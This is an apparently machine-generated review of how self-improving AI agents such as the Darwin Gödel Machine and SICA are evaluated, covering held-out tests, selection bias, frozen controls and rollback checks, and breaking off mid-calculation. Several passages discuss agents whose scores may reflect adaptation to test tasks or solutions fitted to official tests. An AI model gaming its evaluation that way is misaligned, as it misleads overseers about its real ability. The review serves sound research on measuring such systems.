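# Evaluating self-improving AI systems: measuring improvement beyond benchmark scores and documenting regressions

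## Self-improving systems and how they are tested

A self-improving AI system uses its own experience, or feedback on its work, to make lasting changes to itself that later versions build on. Most current examples consist of a large language model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. Together they form an agent, which works on a task by repeatedly checking the current state and acting until it stops. Some agents rewrite their own instructions, while others rewrite the harness code or retrain the model.

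The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors. In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is worth making. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this history, which also includes EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who evaluated the changes by interpreting the output and discarding unproductive rules by hand.

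Practical work on self-improving systems is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them date from 2026, though the search favoured new work. The organisers of a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, described the subject as moving from thought experiments to deployed systems.

### The loop and what it changes

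*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps: diagnose a weakness, propose a change, evaluate the proposal, and install it if it passes. In the paper's example, a coding agent finds from records of its past work that it keeps submitting patches without testing them. It proposes a new instruction for its own prompt, to run the tests before submitting, and tries the new prompt on a set of coding tasks. If the results satisfy the acceptance criteria, the instruction stays in the prompt for all later tasks. This is one update, and it produces a new version of the agent. A reminder that applied only to the current patch would not count as an update, because it would not carry over to the next task.

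The updater is the part of the system that proposes and selects updates. The evaluator assigns the scores and can be a test suite, a trained reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a person.

An update can change the model's weights, which takes a round of training, or it can change only the prompt, memory, tools or harness code. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slower but more stable, and harness changes as faster and easier to reverse. Some systems also revise their own evaluator. These revisions need separate treatment from the start because scores from before and after them may not measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, which is that the system takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator.

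### An early case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's machine would need a proof for every rewrite, but no such proof is available for a real coding agent. An extra tool, for example, may help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests rewrites instead of proving that they help. Its system starts from one simple coding agent with two tools: a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite a whole file. Any of the agent's code can change, but the language model stays frozen.

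Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Every archived agent gets a weight

w = s / (1 + n), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring, so its weight is 0.5. Another also solves 50% but already has four offspring, which brings its weight down to 0.1. The last solves 20%, has no offspring, and gets about 0.047. Their chances come to roughly 77%, 15% and 7%. The rule favours strong agents that the search has not yet exploited, and it never quite rules out a weak one.

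A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement as a software issue. The parent receives this description as an ordinary coding job on its own code, and the result is a child agent. The child is first tested on 10 tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and on 50 more if it can. The leading candidates are tested on a larger set of 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults from public software projects. A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the children could still edit a codebase.

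After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best SWE-bench agent had acquired an editor that could show selected lines and replace single strings, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a rule that discarded every such agent would have eliminated its lineage.

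Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it disabled or altered:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive evidently matters a good deal, but the table compares runs that cost different amounts. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

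The gains carried over to a newer model in the SWE-bench run, but barely in the Polyglot run. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With the same newer model, the Polyglot agent improved only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as signs of generality, but a difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence for it.

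The Darwin Gödel Machine, now considered an early design, did not let its agents alter the archive rule, the choice of parents or the procedure that wrote the improvement instructions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that last procedure part of the program the agent can edit, so the agent can also change how it is modified. They extended the search to reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics. The underlying models and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the choice of parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

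Other recent work changes how the loop accepts edits and what it records. *Reglos* (2026) is a personal memory agent in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 proposes patches to a smaller model's harness. A patch is accepted only if a critic finds no shortcuts in it, answers improve for a set of validation users, and the other memory abilities do not get worse. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a running log. Before each trial, it logs which tasks the edit should fix. Afterwards, it logs the measured outcome of the edit it selected, even when that edit made results worse.

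### Refinement, lasting improvement and recursion

The term "self-improvement" covers processes with very different consequences. In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, but nothing carries over to the next task. In lasting self-improvement, a change carries over to later tasks. Recursive self-improvement also changes the procedure that produces the changes, and uses the changed procedure again. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes similar distinctions. Usage varies, however, and Chen and colleagues apply "bounded self-refinement" to any improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, whether or not it lasts.

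Pu and colleagues give the recursive case an operational definition, which starts from three components. The learned policy, h, is whatever does the task: the model, say, with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias, B, is the set of choices that govern how the policy gets learned or revised, such as the rule for selecting training examples. The bias update function, U, is the procedure that revises those choices. One cycle of improvement then consists of two assignments:

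hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ; hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here A is the learning process, E is new experience, and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. U appears on both sides of the second line because the current procedure produces its own replacement, which does the revising in the next cycle. A system without this feature is not recursive in this sense, however long it keeps improving itself.

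The coding agent that submits untested patches illustrates all three. If it adds an instruction to run tests, it changes only h. If it changes the rule for selecting training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction, it alters B, which affects how later policies are produced. If it changes how it revises such rules, for example by replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, it alters U. One set of test results is not enough to judge a change to U, because the effect appears only in the updates that the new procedure later produces. Pu and colleagues have the agent run whole trial cycles and assess the resulting policies.

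B and U are both parts of the updater, but real systems don't separate the components cleanly. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same code to solve tasks and to write edits, so a better file editor improves both the policy and the editing of the policy. The instruction-writing procedure, the archive and the selection of parents never change. A strict reader could call this an evolving B under a fixed U. Yet Pu and colleagues describe SICA, a similar self-editing coding agent, as reusing a revised updater, although its rule for selecting from the archive also stays fixed. How recursive a system is depends on which components it can revise, which the label "recursive" doesn't specify.

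### Benchmarks, acceptance tests and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. It can play several roles in a self-improving system, and most of the difficulty in interpreting scores comes from confusing those roles.

In a self-improving system, an acceptance test decides whether a proposed update stays. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test is lenient because any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, and the benchmark score only affects its chances of becoming a parent. *Reglos* makes the score part of the entry condition and adds checks on other abilities.

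A held-out test uses tasks whose contents and results never reach the system or its updater, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the tasks out of the training data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, require that nobody has used the tasks to select changes, checkpoints or settings, and that the grader does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the search. The system must also not change during the test. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system improves on one set of tasks and then solves another with updates disabled.

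The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline SWE-bench score comes from tasks that also guided its search, so it is not a held-out score. Scores on those tasks influenced which agents were chosen as parents, and the model that diagnosed failures could read the official tests that the agent had failed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of solutions fitted to those tests, though this does not rule out other ways of cheating on the score. Their cross-benchmark trials come closer to a held-out test. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent, a gain of 4.5 points compared with 30 when the search ran on SWE-bench itself. The smaller gain could mean that Polyglot is poor preparation for SWE-bench, or that part of the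 30-point gain reflects adaptation to the test, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

### What a before-and-after comparison may claim

The usual evidence for self-improvement is the difference in scores between an earlier and a later version of a system on the same tasks. Pu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claims that people base on this difference, which concern an individual update, successors, and meta-improvement.

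The modest conclusion that an update helped requires testing two versions that differ only by that update, under the same declared conditions, on the ability it was supposed to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over a long chain of edits, which supports a claim about the final agent as a whole. It does not show what any single edit contributed, and at least two edits in the chain that led to the final agent lowered the score when they were introduced.

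To show that a gain lasts in later versions, a tester has to keep tracking it after the change is accepted. The later version must contain the change and use it, and the benefit must still appear on a new test. A high final score is weak evidence that the gain lasted, because other gains can outweigh the loss of things an earlier version did well.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the system has become better at improving itself. This requires that the updater changed, that the changed updater produced further updates, and that those updates were better than the ones the old updater would have produced from the same starting point with the same resources. Rising scores do not establish this, because a fixed updater can also produce them. The run in which the starting agent wrote every edit is a closer test. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, which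 suggests that letting the updater evolve helped over the run as a whole. But the two runs built up different archives and cost different amounts, and neither compared the first and last agents' edits to the same code.

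## What is fragmented about current evaluation

Ren and colleagues describe research on self-improving systems as fragmented in its terminology and scope, because closely related methods go by different labels, such as self-correction, meta-prompting and self-play. A glossary would fix much of this, but evaluation would still be fragmented, because two studies can use the same words for their methods and measure different things.

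Evaluation is fragmented, in the sense used here, when studies differ too much in six respects for researchers to compare or combine their results: what changes in the system, the unit used to count the horizon, the baseline, the budget, the tasks, and the properties measured. Comparing two results means attributing the difference between them to the systems rather than the tests. Combining results also requires that they all estimate the same quantity.

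The case that current evaluation is fragmented in this sense runs as follows:

1. Studies of self-improving systems differ in all six respects.
2. Such differences can change the size of a reported gain, or even its direction.
3. Most papers do not report enough for a reader to correct for the differences.
4. A reader therefore cannot rank the gains in different papers or combine them into one estimate.

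The argument could fail if the differences are superficial, or if they are large but documented well enough for a reader to account for them.

### How far the studies differ

Pu and colleagues compare the designs of several prominent systems. SICA is the self-editing coding agent mentioned earlier. Agent Plasticity studies whether models get better at games when they can save tools and notes between rounds. MASS alternates between searching for better workflows and fine-tuning the model that runs them.

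| System | Horizon | What changes | Tasks | Comparison | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 15 self-edits | Agent code, prompts, tools | Coding | First agent against later ones | About $7,000 in model fees |
| Agent Plasticity | 20 or 40 rounds of experience | Tools, skills, notes | Chess, Go, Hex, NetHack | Successive checkpoints on held-out tests | Gain per dollar, rejected edits included |
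| MASS | 2 training cycles | Workflows, model weights | Finance, robotics, pharmacy | Base model against trained models | Token efficiency; training cost unmatched |
| Hyperagents | 100 search iterations | Code of the task agent and of the agent that modifies it | Paper review, robot rewards | Runs with a fixed modifying agent; other search controls | About 33 million tokens for self-edits, evaluation excluded |

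The horizons are the hardest entries to reconcile. A self-edit is a single update, while a training cycle in MASS contains a workflow search and a round of fine-tuning, so two cycles may well alter the system more than 15 self-edits do. A search iteration produces a candidate that may never become an ancestor of the final agent. A round of experience measures how much an agent has done more than how much it has changed. Pu and colleagues therefore treat the four figures as different units of exposure to change, which means that a run of 100 iterations is not fifty times as long a test as two training cycles.

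Four systems chosen for their prominence could exaggerate the variety. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, by Chen and colleagues, provides a larger sample. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. They excluded 49 based on titles and abstracts and another 10 based on the full texts, leaving 114 studies. To qualify, a study had to run a loop that proposed and retained changes based on an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience, report an experiment on the result, and claim an improvement. Studies whose loops failed still counted. Of the 114 studies, 90 call their own system recursively self-improving. The figures below cover those 90 unless the text says otherwise.

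In 52 of them the loop changes part of the system that runs it, in 25 it changes a component that the system later uses, and in 13 it improves a separate target. The tasks have checkable answers in 65 studies and include open-ended work in the other 25. A model's judgement, whether the system's own or another model's, helps to guide development in 34. Chen and colleagues also applied the same coding scheme to 20 better-known works that an earlier survey had selected as representative:

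| Practice | 90 self-labelled studies | 20 established works |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation beyond the development tasks, broadly counted | 90% | 95% |
| Independent tests across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 30% |
| Comparison with another method at a matched budget | 37% | 20% |
| At least two complete reruns, independently tested | 22% | 25% |
| Null control | 19% | 20% |

A null control runs the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, to measure the gain that selection alone would produce. The two columns are similar enough to suggest that the pattern isn't limited to a surge of papers using a fashionable label, although the established works were hand-picked.

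These percentages contain measurement error. An AI assistant read the full texts and proposed codes for 30 items per study. A human coder who had not seen its codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, but humans checked individual codes only in the sample and in the comparisons of improvement procedures. The errors appear to make the field's evaluations look more rigorous than they are. Across the 90 studies, 60% test the final system on tasks not used in any selection, compared with 45% in the human-checked sample.

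Correcting the likely coding errors still wouldn't make the studies alike. They differ in what they change and test, and most of those that could share a baseline or a budget rule don't.

### Whether the differences affect the results

The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30 points higher on SWE-bench than its starting agent, but only 11 points higher than a run in which the starting agent wrote every edit. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its baseline can't tell which comparison it comes from.

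Budgets matter as much. Pu and colleagues cite experiments in which evolving agent programs lost their advantage over simple search once both had comparable feedback and computation, and work on harness optimisation in which an advantage with one attempt per task could reverse with more attempts. The horizon can also decide the result. In the review's case studies, DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and one more round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3, so an evaluation that stopped after two rounds would have missed the decline. Results can also depend on the tasks and graders. MASS improved according to model judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks with executable tests.

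These cases show that the differences can change a conclusion. How often they do so is unknown. In the full set of 114 studies, Chen and colleagues found 24 whose own experiments include a development gain that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent test. But 64 of the 90 self-labelled studies do not report the paired scores needed to detect such a discrepancy, so the 24 documented cases are weak evidence of the underlying rate.

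### Whether a reader can correct for them

Money is the obvious candidate for a common scale for the horizons in the table, but the cost of a change would not show how much it altered the system. SICA's $7,000 works out at roughly $470 per self-edit. Hyperagents used about 330,000 tokens per iteration for self-edits, but converting that to dollars would require the token price and the cost of evaluation, which the figure excludes. Agent Plasticity counts reflection and rejected edits toward its budget.

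About half of the 90 studies give an uncertainty estimate for their main result. Nearly three quarters either ran their self-improvement loop once or do not state how many times they ran it, so readers cannot tell a good method from a lucky run. In eight studies, it is unclear how the evaluation tasks relate to the loop.

Information is scarcest where the claim is most ambitious. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have improved the improvement procedure itself. An independent coder went through what each of them had compared:

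- Four ran an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting artifacts with a matched budget.
- Three did the same without stating that the budgets matched.
- Seven compared a run in which the procedure could change with a run in which it stayed fixed.
- Nine made some other comparison, for example with a different method.
- Three reported no comparison.

Pu and colleagues repeat the count of four in 26 studies (15%) when they argue for paired comparisons of updaters. With so few studies, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 34%.

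Even the four are open to dispute. Chen and colleagues count one of them, MASS, as having a matched budget, but Pu and colleagues describe the resources used to train it as unmatched. Both could be right if the paper gave the two procedures equal resources during the comparison but did not count the training that produced the later one. A stricter reading that counted this training would leave three. Two coders who independently classified the comparisons of improvement procedures also disagreed on 16 of 43, and half of those disagreements were only about whether the paper states a matched budget.

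Most papers lack the information needed for a correction, but a well-controlled comparison within one paper remains sound however odd its tasks are, because both sides faced the same test. Readers can also count how many papers favoured the proposed process, which was 22 of the 23 that compared procedures in some way. That count deserves little weight, since it mixes designs that answer different questions, and a team whose comparison goes badly may well drop the claim or leave the paper unpublished. Because evaluations are fragmented, readers cannot combine or compare the sizes of gains across papers. Chen and colleagues' review compares evaluation practices and does not pool performance gains, because tasks, metrics and budgets differ too much.

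### Frameworks that have been proposed

Several groups have tried to list what everyone should measure. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) name adaptivity, generalisation, efficiency and safety as goals in their overview, and distinguish static, short-horizon and long-horizon evaluation. They discuss retention when they compare self-evolving agents with lifelong learning, which tries to balance keeping old knowledge with acquiring new knowledge.

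They also give the purpose of such an agent a formal statement. If Πⱼ is the version of the agent that meets task Tⱼ, and U is the utility of its performance, then the designer should choose an update strategy that maximises

U(Π₀, T₀) + U(Π₁, T₁) + … + U(Πₙ, Tₙ).

The formula scores each version of the agent only on its current task. If an agent masters spreadsheets, moves on to databases and forgets how to use spreadsheets, the sum doesn't reflect the loss unless the agent gets another spreadsheet task. The formula suits an agent that only needs to do the next task, but a tester who cares about retention has to retest the agent on old tasks.

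Pu and colleagues propose eight checks for testers to repeat across versions: validity of improvement, behavioural safety and alignment, fairness, security and resilience, privacy, transparency, human control, and accountability. Each check has one signal to measure now and another to track over time. For human control, for example, testers measure whether stop and rollback commands work and how quickly, then look for effects outside the system that a rollback does not undo. A sequence of versions passes the joint criterion only if every mandatory requirement holds at every scheduled assessment, so a leak of private data at an intermediate version counts as a failure even if the first and last versions leak nothing.

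That criterion becomes stricter as the number of assessments grows. Suppose all eight requirements are mandatory and a system meets each one at each assessment with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It passes everything about 85% of the time with two assessments (0.99¹⁶), but only about 45% of the time with ten (0.99⁸⁰). Real failures probably cluster, which would make the drop smaller, but joint pass rates from studies with different assessment schedules would still not be comparable.

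*AI with Recursive Self-Improvement*, the call for papers of the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement, makes a much looser proposal, sorting contributions under six headings. One is evaluation and benchmarks. Another is alignment, security and safety, with "long horizon stability" and "regression risk" given as examples but not defined.

| Property | Gao and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement |
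|---|---|---|---|
| New gains | Adaptivity | Independently measured gains, with variance | Evaluation, unspecified |
| Earlier abilities | Discussed under lifelong learning | Retention across versions | Regression risk |
| New conditions | Generalisation | Performance under shift | Not named |
| Cost | Efficiency | Outside the eight checks, but required in comparisons | Not named |
| Safety | A single goal | Separate checks for safety, security, privacy and fairness | A heading with alignment and security |
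| Undoing changes | Not named in the overview | Stop and rollback tests | Rollback |
| Long use | Long-horizon evaluation | Checks repeated across versions | Long-horizon stability |

All three groups look beyond the final score to safety and to behaviour over time, but none of them settles the unit of time. The survey's overview and the workshop call use "long-horizon" without giving a number, and Pu and colleagues leave each study to declare its own horizon. Researchers could adopt any of these lists in full and still use horizons as different as those in the table above.

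The workshop's programme also suggests that a call for papers has limited influence on what researchers study. None of the 106 spotlight, poster and short papers listed in the workshop's *Accepted Papers* has "regression" or "stability" in its title. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, though, and at least one paper, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reports results on long-term convergence.

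### For and against a standard

There is a reasonable case for not standardizing evaluation yet. The field is young. Of the 173 records that Chen and colleagues found, 153 appeared in 2026, and 106 of those appeared in the seven weeks before the search closed. Nobody yet knows which failures matter most in a robot that revises its skills or an agent that reviews papers, and a variety of tests is more likely to uncover them than a single one. A standard adopted now could lead researchers to measure the wrong quantity for years. Chen and colleagues' own coding scheme illustrates this risk, since they froze it after a pilot on 14 papers and then had to revise it three times.

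A shared benchmark has another drawback for self-improving systems, because their updaters search for any change that raises the score. Of the 90 studies, 14 already use their evaluation tasks for selection as well. If every group adopted the same tasks, leakage from those tasks would weaken every group's results.

These are good arguments against a shared benchmark, but they are much weaker against shared controls, which work with any tasks. Suppose a coding agent gains 6 points after its updates and a chess agent, in a separate study, gains 3. Each team also repeatedly tests a frozen control, an unchanged copy of its agent. The coding control's score varies by about 4 points between tests, and the chess control's by half a point, so the gains are about 1.5 and 6 times the usual variation. We can't tell which agent improved more, because coding points and chess points aren't comparable,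 but the evidence of improvement is clearly stronger for the chess agent. The teams can make this comparison as long as they use the same kind of control.

Chen and colleagues apply this principle in their proposed reporting standard, which ties the required controls to the claim. A team that claims only a better final system needs a held-out test, while one that claims its loop works repeatedly needs at least two independent runs from the same start. A team that can't afford more than one run can limit its claim to that run. This option matters for smaller groups because three full runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine would cost about $66,000.

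Controls can also be badly chosen. Two methods may make the same number of proposals but use very different amounts of computation, so "matched budget" means little until a paper names the quantity it matched, as the dispute over MASS illustrates. Some fragmentation would remain even with good controls, because these systems do different things and no control makes gains on different tasks comparable. But that is a poor reason to omit a frozen control. On balance, it is sensible to agree on controls and how to describe them, and to leave the choice of tasks open.

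Testing on separate tasks and comparing systems at matched budgets may be becoming more common, even without a formal standard. Among the self-labelled studies posted from September 2026 onward, 66% tested on tasks that had played no part in selection, compared with 46% of the earlier ones, and the share making matched-budget comparisons rose from 27% to 41%. The samples are small, however, and the 95% interval for the first difference runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 40.

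## Telling a better system from a higher score

A system has improved if it is more likely to succeed at new tasks of the kind its designers intend it for, under the same conditions, including the budget for each task, the tools, any human help and the evaluator. A score only estimates that likelihood, and can rise even when the likelihood hasn't.

To see how, let p(v) be the chance that version v solves a task drawn at random from the whole range of intended tasks. Let p_T(v) be its average chance on the particular tasks in test T, and let S(v) be the score it gets in one run of that test. Then

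S(v) = p(v) + [p_T(v) − p(v)] + [S(v) − p_T(v)].

The first bracket is positive when the version suits the test tasks better than it suits other tasks of the same kind, or when answers have leaked. The second is positive when the version has a lucky run. Repeating the test and averaging the results shrinks the second bracket but leaves the first unchanged, because only new tasks can reveal a poor match between the test and the intended work.

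Measuring improvement also depends on the starting point. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 wrote training data for that same model. The untrained model solved 33% of a fixed set of 100 coding tasks. The first trained version tested solved 8%, and later versions reached 21% and 22%. A chart that began with the first trained version would show the score nearly tripling, although every trained version scored below the untrained model.

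### Chance

An agent's score can change a good deal even when the agent doesn't. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much by testing a control agent that is never updated alongside agents that learn. It has three packs of 140 tasks each, covering coding, office work and queries on manufacturing data. In each pack, the agent learns from 80 tasks, 20 are used to decide whether to keep an update, and 40 are held out for testing. The language model stays frozen. Over three rounds, one of three methods rewrites the text that goes into its prompt: a single instruction, a growing playbook, or a pool of insights from past successes and failures. The agent takes the held-out test before the first round and after each one, and the control takes the same four tests.

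On the office tasks, the frozen control running DeepSeek v4 Pro gained 10, 7.5 and 15 points between its first and last tests in three separate runs. Two of the update methods gained 17.5 points in the third run, only 2.5 more than the unchanged control. Li and colleagues had set the model's temperature to zero, which should remove randomness from its answers, but the hosted service still gave varying results.

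They therefore judge an update method by its excess, its gain minus the frozen control's gain in the matching run. The excess counts as improvement only if it is larger than the noise band, the gap between the control's highest and lowest scores. None of the nine office comparisons with DeepSeek passed this test. On the manufacturing tasks, no valid comparison passed for any of the three models tested. On the coding tasks, seven of nine comparisons passed with DeepSeek, but only three of 15 valid comparisons passed with the models GLM and MiniMax.

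The DeepSeek coding result is weaker than "seven of nine" suggests, because the frozen control's score fell in all three runs:

| Run | Control's four scores (%) | Control's gain | Noise band | Gain a method needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 67.5, 67.5, 65.0, 60.0 | −7.5 | 7.5 | More than 0 |
| Seed 43 | 62.5, 65.0, 62.5, 60.0 | −2.5 | 5.0 | More than 2.5 |
| Seed 44 | 62.5, 62.5, 65.0, 52.5 | −10.0 | 12.5 | More than 2.5 |

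One task is worth 2.5 points, so a method passed if it solved two more tasks at the end than at the start. Subtracting the control's decline is correct if the hosted service got worse over time and lowered every score. If the decline was due to chance, subtracting it adds the control's noise to the method's. Without the subtraction, only three of the nine gains exceed the band.

The band is also a lenient threshold. If all the scores varied independently and no method had any effect, an excess would still exceed the band roughly one time in seven, or about twice in 15 comparisons. That is close to the three times it happened with GLM and MiniMax. But two of those three are better evidence than most of the DeepSeek results, because the pool of insights gained 17.5 and 15 points with GLM. The third GLM run of that method began at 5%, against 72.5% for its control, and Li and colleagues rightly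 exclude it. A frozen control is the right way to show how much scores vary by chance, but four tests per run are too few to measure that variation well.

### Selecting the best candidate

Most updaters try many candidates and favour the ones that score highest, which turns ordinary luck into a bias. Suppose an updater produces 20 candidates that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any task, independently of the others, and each takes a test of 50 tasks. The standard error of one score is

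√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected score of the best candidate is

50% + 1.87 × 7.07 points ≈ 63%.

The search appears to have gained 13 points, although nothing has improved. The chance that at least one candidate scores 60% or more is close to 90%. If the updater retests the winning candidate on fresh tasks, that candidate's expected score is 50% again. Lengthening the test to 500 tasks per candidate also helps, because it lowers the expected best score to about 54%.

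The calculation treats every result as an independent coin toss, which often overestimates the role of luck. If all the candidates face the same tasks and reliably solve the same easy half, their scores will hardly differ, and luck will do little to raise the top score. The spread of a frozen control's repeated scores is a better guide to run-to-run luck than the calculation.

Selecting a system by its score can inflate that score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for scaffolds, programs that arrange several calls to a language model, to solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell by more than 10% for every searched scaffold, compared with about 5% for simple majority voting, which had not been selected by score.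 The 2025 problems may be harder, but that would affect majority voting too. Ten more runs of the chosen scaffolds on the 2024 problems also gave lower accuracy than the searches had reported. The paper proposes retesting the top fifth of candidates with more repetitions before picking a winner, which requires about half as much evaluation as testing every candidate that thoroughly.

The main experiment in *RSIBench-Data* shows how selection can make the results of a whole search harder to interpret. Four agents each wrote training data for a fixed base model on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training for each of the 24 combinations. The agent saw a score after every attempt, and at the end it chose one checkpoint, a saved state of the trained model, for a final test. In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later attempt beat the first one. Meng and colleagues read this as evidence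 that agents can refine their strategies from feedback, but luck alone would produce a higher share. If a run contains k equally good attempts, the first scores highest only one time in k. The median run had 4.5 valid attempts, so a later attempt would win by chance in roughly three quarters of runs.

The other headline figure is that 18 of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score ended on a lower one. The other five returned to the same score. None could have ended higher, because "best" means the highest score in the run. The figure is a good reason not to submit the latest version by default, but it doesn't establish that feedback made the agents worse. Some score changes were far too large to be luck. One agent's checkpoints stayed below 15% on AIME for eight valid attempts, then jumped to 55%, though part of that gain only made up for earlier losses, since the untrained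 model scored 30%.

The final tests show how unreliable a winning score can be. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one agent chose a checkpoint that had scored 64%, but it scored only 52% on the final test, below the untrained model's 61%. Across 12 runs on three benchmarks, the chosen checkpoint's final score differed from its earlier score by 3.9 points on average, and was sometimes higher. Both tests used the same tasks, so retesting could reveal that a checkpoint had scored well by luck, but not that it merely suited those tasks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

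### SICA's rise from 17% to 53%

SICA, the self-editing coding agent, is a good case for the same arithmetic because Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, published the score of every version. In each iteration, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. "Best" means the highest utility,

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

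with U halved when a task times out. Half the weight therefore goes to speed and cost. The tests included a fixed set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and another 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 17% for the original agent to 53% for version 14.

Luck and selection can't account for most of the gain from 17% to 53%. If all 16 versions, including the original, had a true success rate of 17%, each score on 50 tasks would have a standard error of 5.3 points, and the best score would be about 26% on average. The reported 53% is nearly seven standard errors above the starting score. These calculations are approximate because Robeyns and colleagues' figures don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 50, perhaps because of partial credit or missing results, but no plausible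 correction would change the conclusion.

Selection may still have inflated the peak. The last seven versions scored 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%, an average of about 45%. If all seven had a true rate of 45%, the best score would be about 54%. So version 14 was quite possibly no better than its neighbours, and the real rise on these tasks was quite possibly nearer 28 points than 36. The 27% is about two and a half standard errors below the average, which is harder to explain as luck, so version 13 may have been a bad edit. The next version didn't have to inherit that edit, because SICA builds on its best agent rather than its latest.

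We can't tell from this arithmetic how SICA would do on other tasks. The same 50 questions guided all 15 rounds of editing, and Robeyns and colleagues report no score on questions outside that set. Their other results suggest the gains were uneven. The LiveCodeBench score started at 65%, dipped to 54% and ended at 71%, a net rise of less than one standard error. In a separate run on AIME and GPQA questions, the agent barely improved. Robeyns and colleagues think some of the reasoning aids it added may have interrupted a model that already reasoned well by itself.

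### Extra computation

A version that spends more on each task can score higher without being any better at a single attempt. An agent that solves 40% of tasks in one attempt will solve

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

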